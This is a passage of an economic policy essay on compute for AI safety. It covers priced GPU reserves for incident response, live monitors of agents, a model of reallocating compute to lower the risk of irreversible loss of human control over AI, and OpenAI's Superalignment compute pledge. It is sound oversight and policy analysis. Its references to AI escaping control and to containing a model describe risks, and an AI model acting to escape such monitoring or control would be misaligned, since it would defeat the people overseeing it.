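The clearest warning sign is a reserve that nobody has ever tested in a drill. Beckman and colleagues wanted emergency software in "warm standby", with regular test runs and a record of when the last successful run took place, though they had not yet automated the tests. The example developer could hold a drill every quarter, with at least one a year at night and without warning. The duty officer would request all 2,000 GPUs, load an old model and search a real set of transcripts. The developer should time the drill until the model has read its first transcript, not just until the scheduler reports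 that the job has started. If only 1,400 GPUs are working after half an hour, the incident team should plan for 1,400 until engineers have fixed the cause and repeated the drill.

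## What a reservation costs and how to price it

The main cost of reserving a GPU-hour is its opportunity cost, which is the value of the best other use the company gives up. The example developer pays 2.50 dollars an hour for each of its 2,000 reserved GPUs, whether or not anyone uses them. For a company with more demand than chips, the opportunity cost can be several times what it pays for the GPU-hour.

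### Three prices for a GPU-hour

The release evaluation described earlier takes 69,400 GPU-hours. Its cost depends on which price managers use.

| Price (illustrative evaluation) | Dollars per GPU-hour | Cost of the evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| What the developer pays | 2.50 | 174,000 dollars |
| What the market charges for a guaranteed H100 | 5.19 | 360,000 dollars |
| What customers would have paid for the output | 17.10 | 1.19 million dollars |

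The company owes the 2.50 dollars whether or not it reserves the chip, so the figure belongs in the accounts but is a poor guide to the decision. If the company can rent a replacement in time, the reservation costs the market price of that replacement; otherwise, it costs whatever the chip would have earned.

The 17.10 dollars is based on Anthropic's accounts for the first half of 2026, which show revenue of 16.29 billion dollars and serving costs of 2.38 billion. That is about 6.84 dollars of revenue for every dollar spent on serving. If the example developer earns the same ratio, a GPU-hour that costs it 2.50 dollars brings in about 17.10.

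This figure can change quickly. In the first half of 2025, Anthropic earned 1.16 billion dollars on serving costs of 1.02 billion, according to Tom's Hardware. The same calculation for that period gives only 2.84 dollars. Reserving the same chips for the same safety work would have looked six times as expensive a year later.

### Why the average may mislead

Dividing revenue by serving cost gives the average value of a GPU-hour. A reservation takes away the marginal GPU-hours, which may be worth more or less than the average.

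Some of the lost revenue would have gone to marketing, other selling costs and cloud partners. Hindustan Times' *Don’t expect supersize profits from Anthropic any time soon* reports that almost half of Anthropic's sales in that half-year went through the clouds of Alphabet, Amazon and Microsoft, and that sales, marketing and such partnerships took 19 percent of revenue. If losing the sale also eliminated all of those costs, the loss would be 13.90 dollars rather than 17.10. Some marketing costs would remain, so the true figure lies in between.

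The estimate depends on how much demand is unmet. A company with a queue of paying customers loses a sale for every hour it reserves at a busy time, but it can limit the loss by first slowing its free users or its least profitable requests. At night, when traffic is low, the same GPU might have earned nothing.

Refused customers may also leave for good, and the developer then loses more than the price of their requests. That is a real danger in this market. Hindustan Times reports that daily use of OpenAI's Codex, a rival to Anthropic's coding tool, rose tenfold in the months after early August.

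Price cuts affect the revenue from a GPU-hour less than their size suggests. OpenAI charges 20 percent less per token for GPT-6.2 Astra than for GPT-6 Astra. If the example developer cut its prices by 20 percent and its model took just as much compute to run, a GPU-hour would earn 13.70 dollars. But Anthropic told investors that it made its September price cuts "while preserving our margins", partly by making the models more efficient. Each GPU-hour then produces more tokens at a lower price and earns about as much as before.

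The best forgone use of reserved compute may be internal work rather than a sale. Tunguz (2026), in *The Beginning of Scarcity in AI*, quotes OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, on the "very tough trades" the company was making over projects it lacked the compute to pursue. A company's accounts don't show what an abandoned project would have been worth. Anthropic's managers spend about two thirds of their compute on training, research and internal use, so they presumably think an hour of compute is worth at least as much there as another hour would be in serving customers. Either they value research very highly, or the next hour of serving would earn much less than 17.10 dollars.

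Anthropic's rental contracts suggest a lower figure. The company agreed to pay up to 5.70 dollars per H100-equivalent hour for the Colossus chips, which makes sense only if it expected an extra hour to be worth at least about that much. A range of roughly 5 to 17 dollars therefore seems reasonable. The calculations below use the high end, 17.10 dollars, so a reserve that is worthwhile at that price would also be worthwhile at a lower one.

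### What the market charges for certainty

AWS, Amazon's cloud business, sells guaranteed GPUs in "capacity blocks". A customer books machines for fixed dates and pays in advance. Blocks last from one day to several weeks, and customers can book them up to eight weeks ahead, according to ITPro's *AWS just quietly increased EC2 Capacity Block prices*. AWS's *Amazon EC2 Capacity Blocks for ML pricing* lists an H100 GPU at $5.19 an hour in most American regions.

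Prices vary considerably by seller and terms. Holori's *AWS p5.48xlarge Price* lists AWS's ordinary rates in April 2026. Asianet Newsable's *NBIS Stock Rallies As Neocloud Operator Hikes Prices* gives the October rate of Nebius, which rents out GPUs. *Какая амортизация GPU?* (2026) reports the lowest price below, a general rental index from the data firm Silicon Data.

| Way of renting an H100 | Dollars per GPU-hour | Conditions |
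|---|---|---|
| Silicon Data's rental index, August | Close to 3 | Vary by seller |
| AWS, one-year commitment to one family of machines | 4.33 | The customer pays all year |
| Nebius, on demand | 4.50 | Only if a chip is free |
| AWS, capacity block | 5.19 | Fixed dates, payment in advance |
| AWS, on demand | 6.88 | Only if a chip is free |

On-demand capacity is the most expensive option but not the most certain. An on-demand AWS customer pays about a third more than the buyer of a block and can start and stop at any time, but a machine may not be available. According to InfoQ's *AWS Capacity Largely Sold out through 2027, with On-Demand Headroom Reserved* (2026), users report difficulty getting even ordinary machines on demand, although AWS holds some capacity back for such customers.

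A capacity block suits a planned evaluation better than an incident. The example developer could book 965 GPUs for three days before a release for about $360,000. If the final version of the model arrived a week late, the developer would have paid for three days of idle GPUs and would still have to find others for the evaluation. An incident team needs GPUs that are guaranteed to be available on any date, so in practice somebody has to pay for them all year.

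The price of a reserved block has also risen. In a worked example on AWS's page, a customer pays 3.93 dollars per H100-hour for a block in March 2025, and the price is now 32 percent higher. AWS raised its block prices by about 15 percent in January 2026 and, according to Converge Digest's *AWS Raises EC2 Prices by About 20% for AI GPU Reservations* (2026), by about 20 percent in July. Customers pay the price in force on the day they book, even if AWS raises it before the block begins, so booking early gives some protection.

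A company that needs compute at short notice may be unable to rent it even at a high price. In September a customer in China offered 100,000 yuan a month per server to rent H100 servers for three months, well above the highest price in the local index, and found no supplier, according to Shanghai Metals Market's *H100 in the Yangtze River Delta breaks 87,000*. This is a single case, and American export controls make China's chip market unusual, but it supports arranging a reserve in advance.

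Long commitments earned little discount in Shanghai Metals Market's *H100 five-year closed-end price rises to 84,000, index still consolidates*, which lists a five-year offer at 84,000 yuan, about 3 percent below a one-year lease at 87,000 yuan.

### What the market pays for patience

Model providers also sell different levels of certainty for tokens. OpenAI's *Flagship models* gives these prices for GPT-6.2 Astra in late 2026.

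| Service | Dollars per million output tokens | Compared with standard |
|---|---|---|
| Ultrafast | 120, rising to 240 in March 2027 | 3 times, then 6 times |
| Fast | 80 | 2 times |
| Standard | 40 | |
| Background, within 2 hours | 28 | 30% less |
| Background, within 8 hours | 24 | 40% less |
| Batch, usually within 24 hours | 20 | 50% less |

OpenAI promises 99.9 percent uptime and steadier speed at busy times for fast mode, which it used to call priority processing. The doubled price covers greater speed as well as reliability, so it overstates what customers pay for certainty alone. But according to OpenAI's *Fast mode for API Customers*, if a customer's use rises too quickly, OpenAI may send the extra requests to the standard service. This could well happen to an incident team that suddenly starts to search millions of transcripts.

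Customers who want a firmer guarantee can buy provisioned throughput from some clouds. They pay in advance for a fixed rate of tokens, whether or not they use it. This is the commercial equivalent of the guaranteed token rate a developer can give its own safety team.

Most of the discount comes from the first two hours of waiting. A customer who can wait two hours saves 30 percent, one who can wait eight hours saves 40 percent, and one who can wait a full day saves 50 percent. Two hours is probably long enough for the provider to fit many requests around the busiest moments.

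Patient customers also risk having their work cancelled or refused. If OpenAI can't finish a batch in time, it cancels the rest and charges only for completed work, according to OpenAI's *Batch API FAQ*. OpenAI's older Flex service, which it is winding down, also costs half the standard price. OpenAI may refuse Flex requests when capacity is short, and its *Flex processing* advises customers to try again later or pay the standard rate.

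A developer can take emergency capacity from customers who have accepted a delay for a discount, such as a 24-hour wait for half the price. These customers lose nothing if an incident team takes the chips for three hours and the batch still finishes on time. The developer should therefore try to lend its reserve to them first.

Some safety work can also wait. Sail Research, which sells model access, lists evaluations among the typical uses of its cheapest and slowest service. A slow service is suitable for a routine test of an old model, but not for the last test before a release decision.

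### When an idle GPU pays for itself

A standing reserve should grow as long as the next GPU prevents more harm than it costs. The developer should hold one more GPU if

P(needed) × cost of shortfall > P(idle) × cost of idleness

P(needed) is the share of hours in which responders would use that GPU, and P(idle) is the share in which they would not. The cost of idleness is the 17.10 dollars the GPU could have earned in an hour. The cost of shortfall is the harm one more GPU-hour would have prevented, minus the same 17.10 dollars, since a GPU that responders are using can't serve customers either.

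At the example developer, incidents are active in 4 percent of all hours, and responders need more than 500 GPUs in half of those. They need the 500th GPU in 2 percent of hours and leave it idle in the other 98 percent. Each hour of use has to make up for 0.98 ÷ 0.02 = 49 idle hours, which cost 49 × $17.10, or about $838. Responders need the 3,000th GPU in only 0.2 percent of hours, so each hour of use has to make up for 499 idle ones.

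| GPU (illustrative) | Hours a year in which responders need it | Harm it must prevent per hour of use, if otherwise idle | The same, if lent out at 80% of its value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500th | 175 | 838 dollars | 168 dollars |
| 1,000th | 92 | 1,610 dollars | 320 dollars |
| 2,000th | 36 | 4,190 dollars | 840 dollars |
| 3,000th | 18 | 8,530 dollars | 1,710 dollars |

Leaving any of these GPUs idle means giving up roughly $150,000 a year. The 3,000th does safety work for a tenth as many hours, so it has to prevent ten times as much harm per hour to justify the same expense.

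If the developer can lend an idle GPU to other teams or to customers willing to wait, and recover 80 percent of its normal value, it loses only 3.42 dollars an hour, and every threshold falls to a fifth of its level without lending. That 80 percent may be optimistic, since OpenAI charges customers who agree to wait 50 to 70 percent of its standard price. At 50 percent, the thresholds would be 419 dollars for the 500th GPU and 4,270 for the 3,000th. But work that can wait also lets a provider fill its machines more evenly, so a GPU-hour of batch work may earn more than half as much as an ordinary one.

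If the developer could rent extra H100s all year at AWS's block price, the cost of idleness would be 5.19 dollars, and the 500th GPU would need to prevent only about 254 dollars of harm per hour of use. This is a strong reason to look for outside capacity before taking chips from customers. Outside capacity may be hard to find, since InfoQ reports that AWS's large committed capacity is mostly sold out through 2027.

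### Why fast preemption usually beats idle machines

Instead of keeping GPUs idle, a developer can take them from running jobs when an incident starts. Suppose the 350 incident hours a year come from ten incidents, and responders take 2,000 GPUs each time. Training jobs that save checkpoints every hour lose about 1,000 GPU-hours of work per incident, and another 1,500 are wasted if reassigning the GPUs takes 45 minutes. At $17.10 per GPU-hour, that costs about $43,000 per incident, or $430,000 a year.

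Keeping the same 2,000 GPUs idle would cost about 295 million dollars a year in lost revenue. For the extra cost, the developer would get to start about 45 minutes earlier, at more than 29 million dollars per incident. Having engineers make preemption faster would be far cheaper.

There is little evidence that 45 minutes usually matters much, since the incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic unfolded over many hours or went unnoticed for months. Minutes may matter for containment, but stopping a model takes hardly any GPU time.

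A small idle reserve is easier to justify. Keeping 500 GPUs free costs about $73 million a year, or $7.3 million per incident, and fully covers half of all incident hours. It also protects the company if preemption fails, for instance because an intruder damaged the scheduler. Even so, managers should ask whether 100 idle GPUs would be enough to start the investigation while the rest become available.

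Live monitors still need their own chips, because their P(idle) is low and a monitor that starts 45 minutes late lets 45 minutes of actions through unchecked.

### Where the rule breaks down

Most of the harm from an incident may fall on outsiders, which is the most serious problem with letting a developer apply this rule itself. Suppose the 500th GPU would prevent $2,000 of harm per hour of use, but only $500 of that would fall on the developer, through lawsuits, refunds and lost customers. The GPU passes the test at $838 only if the developer counts outsiders' losses as well as its own, so an honest answer has to include them.

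The probabilities are also guesses. The threshold for the 500th GPU would rise from 838 dollars to about 3,400 if incidents were active in 1 percent of hours instead of 4, and fall to about 410 if they were active in 8 percent. For the upper part of the reserve, the break-even value depends even more on the largest incidents. Under the sizing example's more pessimistic assumption that demand exceeds 6,000 GPUs in 5 percent of incident hours, the 3,000th GPU breaks even at about 3,600 dollars rather than 8,530.

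Including catastrophes makes the calculation close to useless. Suppose a late start adds a 1 in 100,000 chance, per incident, of a disaster that costs $1 trillion. The expected loss is $10 million, which is enough to justify spending $7.3 million on 500 idle GPUs. If the chance is 1 in a million, the expected loss is $1 million, which doesn't justify the spending on its own. Nobody can tell these two probabilities apart, so the result depends on which one the analyst chooses.

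The rule also assumes that each extra GPU prevents a known amount of harm, but the first few hundred probably do the most urgent work, while the 3,000th only makes a log search slightly faster.

Managers can still use the rule in reverse by first deciding how many hours of shortage they will accept, such as the 36 hours a year that come with 2,000 GPUs. They can then see from the table that this choice implies an hour of the last GPU is worth at least 840 dollars to them if they lend it out and 4,190 if they don't. If the release board readily delays a launch worth millions to avoid a small risk, but managers refuse to pay 840 dollars here, one of those decisions is probably wrong.

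### Charging teams inside the company

The developer also has to decide what its teams pay for chips, because that affects how they use a reservation. It could give the safety team a free allotment, charge the team for what it uses, or issue credits that teams can trade.

Under a free allotment, the company gives the safety team its 5,000 GPUs without charging for them. A duty officer who needs chips overnight doesn't have to worry about a budget, and nobody has to put a dollar value on a disaster before testing for it.

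But unused hours are then worth nothing to the team. If managers cut any allotment that looks underused, the team has a strong incentive to fill its chips with runs that hardly matter, and the high usage will look like proof that it needs them all. A fixed allotment also becomes a smaller share of total compute as the company grows. If the example developer doubled its chips to 200,000 and left safety with 5,000, the safety share would fall from 5 to 2.5 percent without anyone deciding to cut it.

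**Charging for use** means that each team has a budget and pays for its GPU-hours. A team billed $174,000 for an evaluation has a reason to drop repeat runs that can't change the result. Managers also learn which work costs the most.

However, a badly chosen price can sharply reduce the safety team's compute. The team now has 5,000 GPUs, which cost 300,000 dollars a day at 2.50 dollars a GPU-hour. If the finance department charged the "true" opportunity cost of 17.10 dollars and left the budget unchanged, the team could pay for only about 730 GPUs. A price that follows demand would cause a milder shortage before every big launch, when customers want the most chips and the safety team has the most to test.

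Charging also works badly when the team that pays is not the one that benefits. A safety team that cancels a rerun saves money in its own budget, while the harm from a missed fault falls on customers and the public. Billing the team whose work creates the need for the compute is better. The product team that wants to launch a model could pay for its evaluation, and teams that run agents could pay for the monitors that check them. Someone outside the product team must then decide how much testing is enough, or the product team will save money by asking for less.

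Under a system of **tradable credits**, every team receives credits for a certain number of GPU-hours and may sell those it doesn't need. A safety team with a quiet month can sell credits to researchers and buy more before a release. The finance department doesn't have to guess the value of a GPU-hour, because the teams reveal it when they trade.

The safety team is likely to sell GPU-hours when prices are low and buy them when prices are high. Suppose it sells 10,000 GPU-hours in March at 5 dollars each. In a launch week, when the price is 17.10 dollars, the 50,000 dollars it earned would buy back only about 2,900 hours. Richer teams can also outbid it, and a manager who wants more chips for training can press it to sell "just this once". A market is of little use during an incident because responders can't wait for someone to offer them GPU-hours.

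The example developer should use different systems for different work. Live monitors and the incident reserve should be free to their users, and nobody should be able to sell the right to recall reserved chips. Product teams can pay for release evaluations. Safety research can wait, so credits do less harm there, as long as researchers can't sell so much that they fall below their guaranteed share for the quarter.

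Teams that borrow idle chips from the reserve should pay perhaps 50 to 70 percent of the normal internal price, in line with what OpenAI charges customers who are willing to wait. The payments should go to the company's central budget. If the safety team kept them, it would come to depend on the income and might be tempted to lend out even the 500 GPUs it is supposed to keep free.

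## Taking the compute from customers or from capability research

A developer that wants more compute for safety work, and can't buy it in time, has to take it from customers or from capability research. If it takes compute from customers, they would immediately get slower replies or tighter usage limits. Taking it from capability research would also hurt customers, because they would have to wait longer for better models.

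Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, uses the model of compute allocation mentioned earlier to compare the losses from taking compute from customers and from capability research. The model starts with 50 percent of compute in capability research, 5 percent in safety research and 45 percent serving customers, the same split as the example developer's.

### How the model works

The model covers the period from when AI can do all of a company's software engineering to when it outperforms top human experts at virtually all intellectual work. If the developer keeps its starting shares unchanged, which Gan calls full speed, this period lasts 18 months. Over that time, its stock of chips doubles every six months.

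The speed of capability research is proportional to the square root of its compute, so four times as many chips make it twice as fast. Research also speeds up as models improve, because the models help with it. With the same compute, it is ten times as fast at the end as at the start.

Safety research produces knowledge that makes every later model less dangerous. With 5 percent of compute, it halves the danger about every eight months. Half of this learning comes from studying models the company already has in use, which needs no dedicated compute. The other half grows with the square root of safety's share of compute, so raising that share from 5 to 14.77 percent speeds up learning by only 36 percent.

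The catastrophe in the model is an irreversible loss of human control over AI. Its probability per month, called the hazard, is

hazard = (state risk + step risk × speed of progress) × e^(−S)

where S is the safety knowledge so far. State risk comes from running a model of a given ability for another month. Step risk comes from each gain in ability, however long the gain takes. Slower research means more months of state risk, but it also gives safety knowledge more time to build up before the most dangerous models arrive.

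A regulator sets the shares to minimize total risk within two limits. The service budget caps customers' losses, in the main results at 11.5 percent of the value of the services they would have received over the 18 months. Under the deadline, no level of capability may arrive more than 12 months late, because a rival could otherwise overtake the developer.

### Why halving research costs only four months

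Suppose the developer halves the research share, from 50 to 25 percent. Research then runs at 1/√2, or 71 percent, of its former speed. If the stock of chips stayed the same, the 18 months would become 25.5, a delay of 7.5 months.

But the stock doubles every six months, so research capacity, its square root, doubles every twelve. Gan measures progress by the research capacity the developer has accumulated, and calls this the research clock. The slowed developer finishes once it has accumulated as much as the full-speed developer did in 18 months:

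0.71 × (2^(t/12) − 1) = 2^(18/12) − 1 = 1.83

This gives 2^(t/12) = 3.59 and t = 22.1 months. The delay is 4.1 months instead of 7.5 because the slowed developer does the last and largest part of its work with far more chips than it had at the start.

The result depends on suppliers continuing to deliver chips. Gan calls the six-month doubling time illustrative and notes that Anthropic's spending on compute grew that fast between mid-2025 and mid-2026, which was unusually quick. If suppliers fell behind, the delay would move back towards 7.5 months.

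### Which source costs customers less

The value of customers' services also grows with the square root of their compute, so each further chip taken from them reduces that value by more than the last. With a service budget of 11.5 percent, the regulator can cut customers' share of compute from 45 to 35.2 percent and raise the safety share to 14.77 percent. Customers lose about 22 percent of their compute but only 11.5 percent of the value of their services.

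Slowing capability research makes customers wait longer for better models and for the chips that the research will no longer need once it reaches the second milestone. The harm from getting the chips later depends on how many of them customers can use. The table's figures follow from Gan's results and apply to a developer that has already raised its safety share to 14.77 percent and wants one more percentage point.

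| Source of one more percentage point for safety | Fall in the chance of catastrophe, points | Loss to customers, % of 18 months' services | Points per 1% lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customers | 1.4 | 1.3 | 1.1 |
| Research, if customers can later use all the freed chips | 1.7 | 2.1 | 0.8 |
| Research, if customers can never use more than 45% of chips | 1.7 | 1.2 | 1.5 |

Taking the percentage point of compute from capability research always reduces risk more in this comparison, because it gives safety research more time. Taking it from customers is still cheaper if they can use more than 63.5 percent of all compute after the second milestone. Below that level, taking it from capability research is cheaper.

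Gan notes that Anthropic's IPO filing contains some evidence for both possibilities. The company's shared pool of compute suggests that freed chips could serve customers, but it also warns that it may end up with leased or dedicated machines that don't suit its needs. A more basic doubt is that the model assumes capability research stops at the second milestone. A developer that went on to build stronger models would free few chips for customers, so its position would probably resemble the last row of the table.

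### When to spend the extra compute

In the main result, the chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 51 percent. Raising the safety share to 14.77 percent and keeping it there is not enough to achieve this, because the regulator also has to use most of the extra compute early. Every rule below takes the compute from customers and stays within the same service budget.

| Rule | Safety share | Risk if full speed means 75% | Risk if full speed means 25% |
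|---|---|---|---|
| Full speed | 5% | 75.0% | 25.0% |
| Constant share | 14.77% | 57.7% | 16.3% |
| Two stages | 25.8%, then 5% | 52.1% | 14.2% |
| Twelve stages | Over a third at first, falling to 5% | 51.0% | 13.8% |

Knowledge gained early protects against more of the danger, because more of it is still to come. Using compute early also takes less away from customers, because the company has fewer chips then and its models are weaker. The two-stage rule achieves nearly all of the improvement, and a company could follow it much more easily than a twelve-step schedule.

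"Early" refers to capability level. The two-stage rule switches when the developer has covered 30 percent of the distance between the milestones, which happens around month 12 of 18 by the model's formula. The twelve-stage rule returns to a 5 percent share halfway to the second milestone, at about month 15.

Early spending looks best if safety knowledge lasts. If half of the protection from early research has worn off by the time the strongest models arrive, the risk rises to 87 percent at full speed and to 77 percent under a constant safety share of 14.5 percent.

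The result also depends on whether better models speed up safety research. In the baseline, they make capability research ten times as fast but safety research no more productive, an assumption that seems hard to justify. Gan shows that the ratio of safety compute to customer compute can rise over time only if safety research becomes more than about three times as productive between the milestones. Passing that threshold may not be enough to reverse the result, but a tenfold rise in productivity would put it in doubt.

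### What Anthropic's accounts imply

When capability research has more than 64 percent of the chips, it becomes the better source of compute, even if customers could later use every freed chip. A percentage point is a small part of such a large share, so losing it delays the second milestone less. Customers have less compute to begin with, so each further cut affects them more.

At least 73 percent of Anthropic's compute spending in the first half of 2026 went to uses other than serving paying customers. Gan concludes that extra safety compute should come from slowing capability research rather than from customers whose compute the company already rations.

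The margin is smaller than 73 percent suggests, because that figure includes free users, safety work and the company's everyday use of Claude. Excluding free users lowers it to 66 percent, Tom's Hardware's minimum estimate. If safety work accounts for 6 percent of the rest, in line with Anthropic's estimate, the capability share is between 62 and 69 percent, before subtracting everyday use. The 64 percent threshold is within that range, so the accounts point towards research but do not settle the question.

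Whether it is cheaper to take compute from customers or from capability research can also differ between companies and between years. Gan cites estimates that research and development made up about three quarters of OpenAI's compute spending in 2024 but only about half in 2025. On the 2025 figure, taking compute from customers would be cheaper, as long as customers could later use the freed chips.

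A company left to itself would probably not follow this rule. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the filing as saying that Anthropic will not slow the frontier on its own, and that it will lose to rivals if it fails to automate its research. Anthropic would therefore be most reluctant to take compute from capability research, which is where the compute should come from according to the model.

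### How far to trust the result

The 75 percent, the 18 months and the one-year deadline all come from *How to pace the US frontier* (2026), a set of regulatory proposals by the AI Futures Project, a research group that forecasts AI progress. The group offers its figures "for the sake of example" and says it is highly uncertain about how fast AI will improve and how hard it will be to control. The fall from 75 to 51 percent is therefore not a forecast.

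The choice between customers and research doesn't depend on the 75 percent starting risk, because changing it affects both sides of the comparison equally. Other assumptions matter a good deal, and the table shows how the 63.5 percent threshold moves when Gan changes them one at a time.

| Assumption | Customers are cheaper if they can later use more than |
|---|---|
| Baseline | 63.5% of compute |
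| Research starts with 65% of compute | 97.4% |
| Research starts with 35% of compute | 46.6% |
| Research speed depends only weakly on compute (power of 0.3) | 98.2% |
| Research speed is proportional to compute | 41.1% |
| Customers' benefit levels off faster (power of 0.25) | 239.9% |
| Customers' benefit levels off more slowly (power of 0.75) | 42.9% |
| Safety research is a tenth as productive | 38.2% |
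| The service budget is 34.5% | 106.5% |

Safety research keeps some chips, so customers can never use more than about 95 percent. If the threshold is above that level, research is always the better source. The answer depends most on how customers value extra compute. Studies of how demand for tokens responds to price suggest that customers' benefit levels off very quickly, which favours taking compute from research, but those studies cover only the short run. The model also measures services with an index instead of money, so its results can't be compared directly with revenue per GPU-hour.

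The productivity of safety research is also a guess. The AI Futures Project suggests that strict risk limits could reduce the 75 percent risk to about 40 percent. Gan assumes that a 12-month pause at the start would produce this reduction and calculates how productive safety research must be for that to happen. If the true productivity were a quarter of that estimate, the full-speed risk would be 98 percent, and nearly tripling the safety share would lower it by only about one percentage point.

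The model's weakest part is its treatment of rivals. It has one developer with no interest in profit, and competitors appear only as a 12-month deadline, which is an estimate of how long China would need to catch up if the whole United States stopped. The AI Futures Project puts the current American lead at only 4 to 8 months, and a single company may be weeks ahead of a competitor in the same city. If customers can't use more compute, the best constant rule delays the developer by 1.2 months. That is well within the deadline, but a real company could lose its lead in that time.

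Gan used Anthropic's Claude to derive and check the algebra and to write the simulation code, then checked the output. Anyone can confirm the four-month delay with a calculator, but the simulations should be replicated independently.

### What carries over to evaluations and incidents

The safety work in this model is long-run research whose results accumulate. A release evaluation or a log search informs one decision and then loses most of its value, so a developer shouldn't apply the model's research schedule to its reserved chips.

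The early-spending rule would be particularly dangerous. At full speed, three quarters of the modelled danger falls in the second half of capability development, which lasts only about three months. By then, the twelve-stage rule has cut the safety share back to 5 percent, because new research would have little time to produce benefits. But evaluations, monitoring and incident response are most useful in those months. A company can build its monitors and practise its drills early, but it can't bring its release evaluations forward.

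The square-root rules give a rough estimate of how much a reservation would affect research or customers. Suppose the example developer (illustrative figures) gives safety another 2,000 GPUs for the full 18 months. If the GPUs come from research, the second milestone arrives about 7 days later on the research clock. If they come from customers, the value of customers' service falls by about 2.2 percent, equivalent to losing 12 days of average service.

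Incident response takes very little compute from either group. If responders borrow 2,000 GPUs for 350 hours a year, capability research falls behind by about 7 hours a year, plus any work lost when jobs stop. If they take the same GPUs from customers instead, customers lose the equivalent of about 8 hours of service a year. These figures are too close, and the assumptions too rough, to justify changing the order proposed earlier, in which responders take GPUs from batch research first.

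For a permanent increase in safety compute, the developer could reasonably take chips from both customers and capability research. Each further chip taken from either use does more harm to it than the last, so taking a few from each often does less harm than taking them all from one.

### Fixed minimum shares

The AI Futures Project would have the government set minimum shares for how companies use their compute. Companies would have to use, for example, at least 70 percent for serving outside customers and at least 25 percent for safety research whose results they publish, which would leave at most 5 percent for capability research. They could also meet the safety minimum by donating compute to outside nonprofits.

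At the example developer (illustrative), capability research would drop from 50,000 GPUs to 5,000. Safety would get 20,000 of the freed GPUs, going from 5,000 to 25,000, and customers would get the other 25,000, going from 45,000 to 70,000. By the research clock, the 18 months would become about 33, a delay of 15 months, which is more than the deadline in Gan's model allows. If safety work also helped capability as much as another 5 percent of compute would, as the AI Futures Project assumes, the delay would be about 10 months.

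Publication is meant to solve the problem of telling safety research from capability research. A company that used its safety chips for capability research would pay for all of it, and publishing the results would share the benefit with every competitor. The minimum would start at 5 percent, low enough to do little harm if companies spent it all on capabilities, and would rise once auditors had seen how well the rule worked.

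Gan's simulations quantify the earlier point that fixing shares in advance does little harm unless safety research also advances capability. At the baseline budget, not knowing whether safety research advances capability adds up to 5.9 percentage points to the risk, compared with what a fully informed regulator could achieve. If safety research doesn't advance capability, the other unknowns add at most 0.15 percentage points.

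The group lists several weaknesses of its own proposal:

- Researchers may avoid testing safety methods on the company's real models and code, because they would have to publish the details. Their work would then be less useful.
- Companies could use outside customers to advance their own research, for example by buying back data that a customer had generated with the model. The group would therefore ban them from buying such data and from training on customers' data.
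- A fixed share adds most of its extra time while models are still fairly weak, and the group would prefer to have that time late, when the danger is greater and AI can help with safety research.

The last point conflicts with Gan's results, in which the best rules with large service budgets slow capability research mainly at the start. An early delay gives safety knowledge more time to grow before every later model arrives, and the added months of exposure come while models are still relatively harmless. Much of the disagreement depends on whether stronger models will make safety research much faster. The AI Futures Project expects them to help, but the baseline version of Gan's model leaves out this effect.

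Like any compute share, these minimums wouldn't guarantee chips for urgent work. The publication rule is also a poor fit for such work, because a company couldn't safely publish the full results of a hacking evaluation or logs that contain customers' data. The proposal lets auditors approve exceptions, but an incident team can't wait for approval. The law should therefore count urgent safety work towards the minimum and let auditors review it afterwards.

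Customer demand may also be too low to fill a 70 percent share. Customers would have 56 percent more chips than before, and any they didn't use would sit idle.

### Moving compute once a threshold is crossed

The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, proposes that the government first specify which kinds of automated AI research pose severe risks, and at what level. If a company crossed that threshold, the government would encourage it to move chips and staff out of the risky research. Those chips and staff could go to serving customers and building new applications, or to making models safer and society more resilient. The proposal sets no fixed shares.

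This requires little sacrifice until someone crosses the threshold, but the threshold will be hard to set. The Institute for Progress itself reports conflicting evidence on whether automation is already speeding up AI progress. Anthropic's own tests suggest faster progress with its recent Mythos models, while independent tests by Epoch AI showed no acceleration as of August 2026.

The proposal also doesn't specify how to divide the chips between customers and safety. As it stands, a company could use all of them for customers, earn more money and do no extra safety work. The proposal lists the best use of the freed resources, and whether the government should influence that use, among its open questions.

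Speed is another difficulty. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues at the same think tank warn that their preferred strategy will be impossible to carry out without preparation now. A company that has never moved thousands of chips from research to other work is unlikely to manage it well in a crisis. The drills that test an incident reserve would be useful practice.

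The same researchers aren't certain that slowing AI development would do more good than harm. It could delay economic growth and new medicines, and governments may regulate badly. They also worry about waiting until something goes wrong, because frightened politicians might then choose cruder measures, such as a ban on new data centers. According to Semafor, supporters of faster AI development have attacked a broader plan from the AI Futures Project because they don't believe that superintelligent AI would inevitably destroy humanity.

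### The chips that training pauses freed

OpenAI and Anthropic both paused some of their training in August and September 2026. It is unclear what they did with the freed chips. They may have served more customers, run other experiments, given safety teams more capacity or left some machines idle.

The answer would be direct evidence of how much freed compute customers can use, a key assumption in Gan's model. If the chips were serving customers within a few days, delaying capability research would probably hurt customers more than people who doubt that compute can be redeployed assume. If many chips stood idle because they were set up for training, taking compute from research would seem to hurt customers less.

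A pause of a few weeks can't settle the question, because engineers may not bother to reconfigure machines they expect to need again soon. A permanent change would give them time and a reason to do it. Each company could still provide useful evidence by publishing the GPU-hours that went to customers, capability research and safety work in the weeks before, during and after its pause, along with the hours that chips sat idle.

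## Percentage pledges and legal duties to provide compute

The AI Futures Project's minimum shares are only a proposal, but in 2023 OpenAI publicly pledged 20 percent of its compute to a branch of safety research. People still dispute what the pledge meant and whether the company has kept it.

### What OpenAI promised

OpenAI made the pledge in *Introducing Superalignment*, published on 5 July 2023, which announced a new research team. The Superalignment team was to find ways to ensure that AI systems much smarter than people follow human intent, and OpenAI aimed to solve the problem in four years. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder and the chief scientist, led the team with Jan Leike, the head of alignment.

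OpenAI worded the promise in two ways in its announcement. In the opening paragraph, it said it was starting the team and dedicating 20 percent of the compute it had secured to date "to this effort". Further down, it promised "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" to superintelligence alignment and said it expected many teams to contribute. It also described the new team's work as an addition to its existing efforts to make models such as ChatGPT safer.

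The words "to date" limit the promise to compute that OpenAI had secured by July 2023. The South China Morning Post left them out, reporting that OpenAI was dedicating 20 percent of the compute "it has secured over the next four years". A reader could easily take that to mean a fifth of everything the company would acquire by 2027.

### What the team received

Sutskever and Leike left in May 2024, and OpenAI then disbanded the team and reassigned its roughly 25 remaining members. Days later, Kahn (2024) reported in the Fortune article *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* that the team had never received anything close to the promised amount. He cited half a dozen unnamed people familiar with the team's work.

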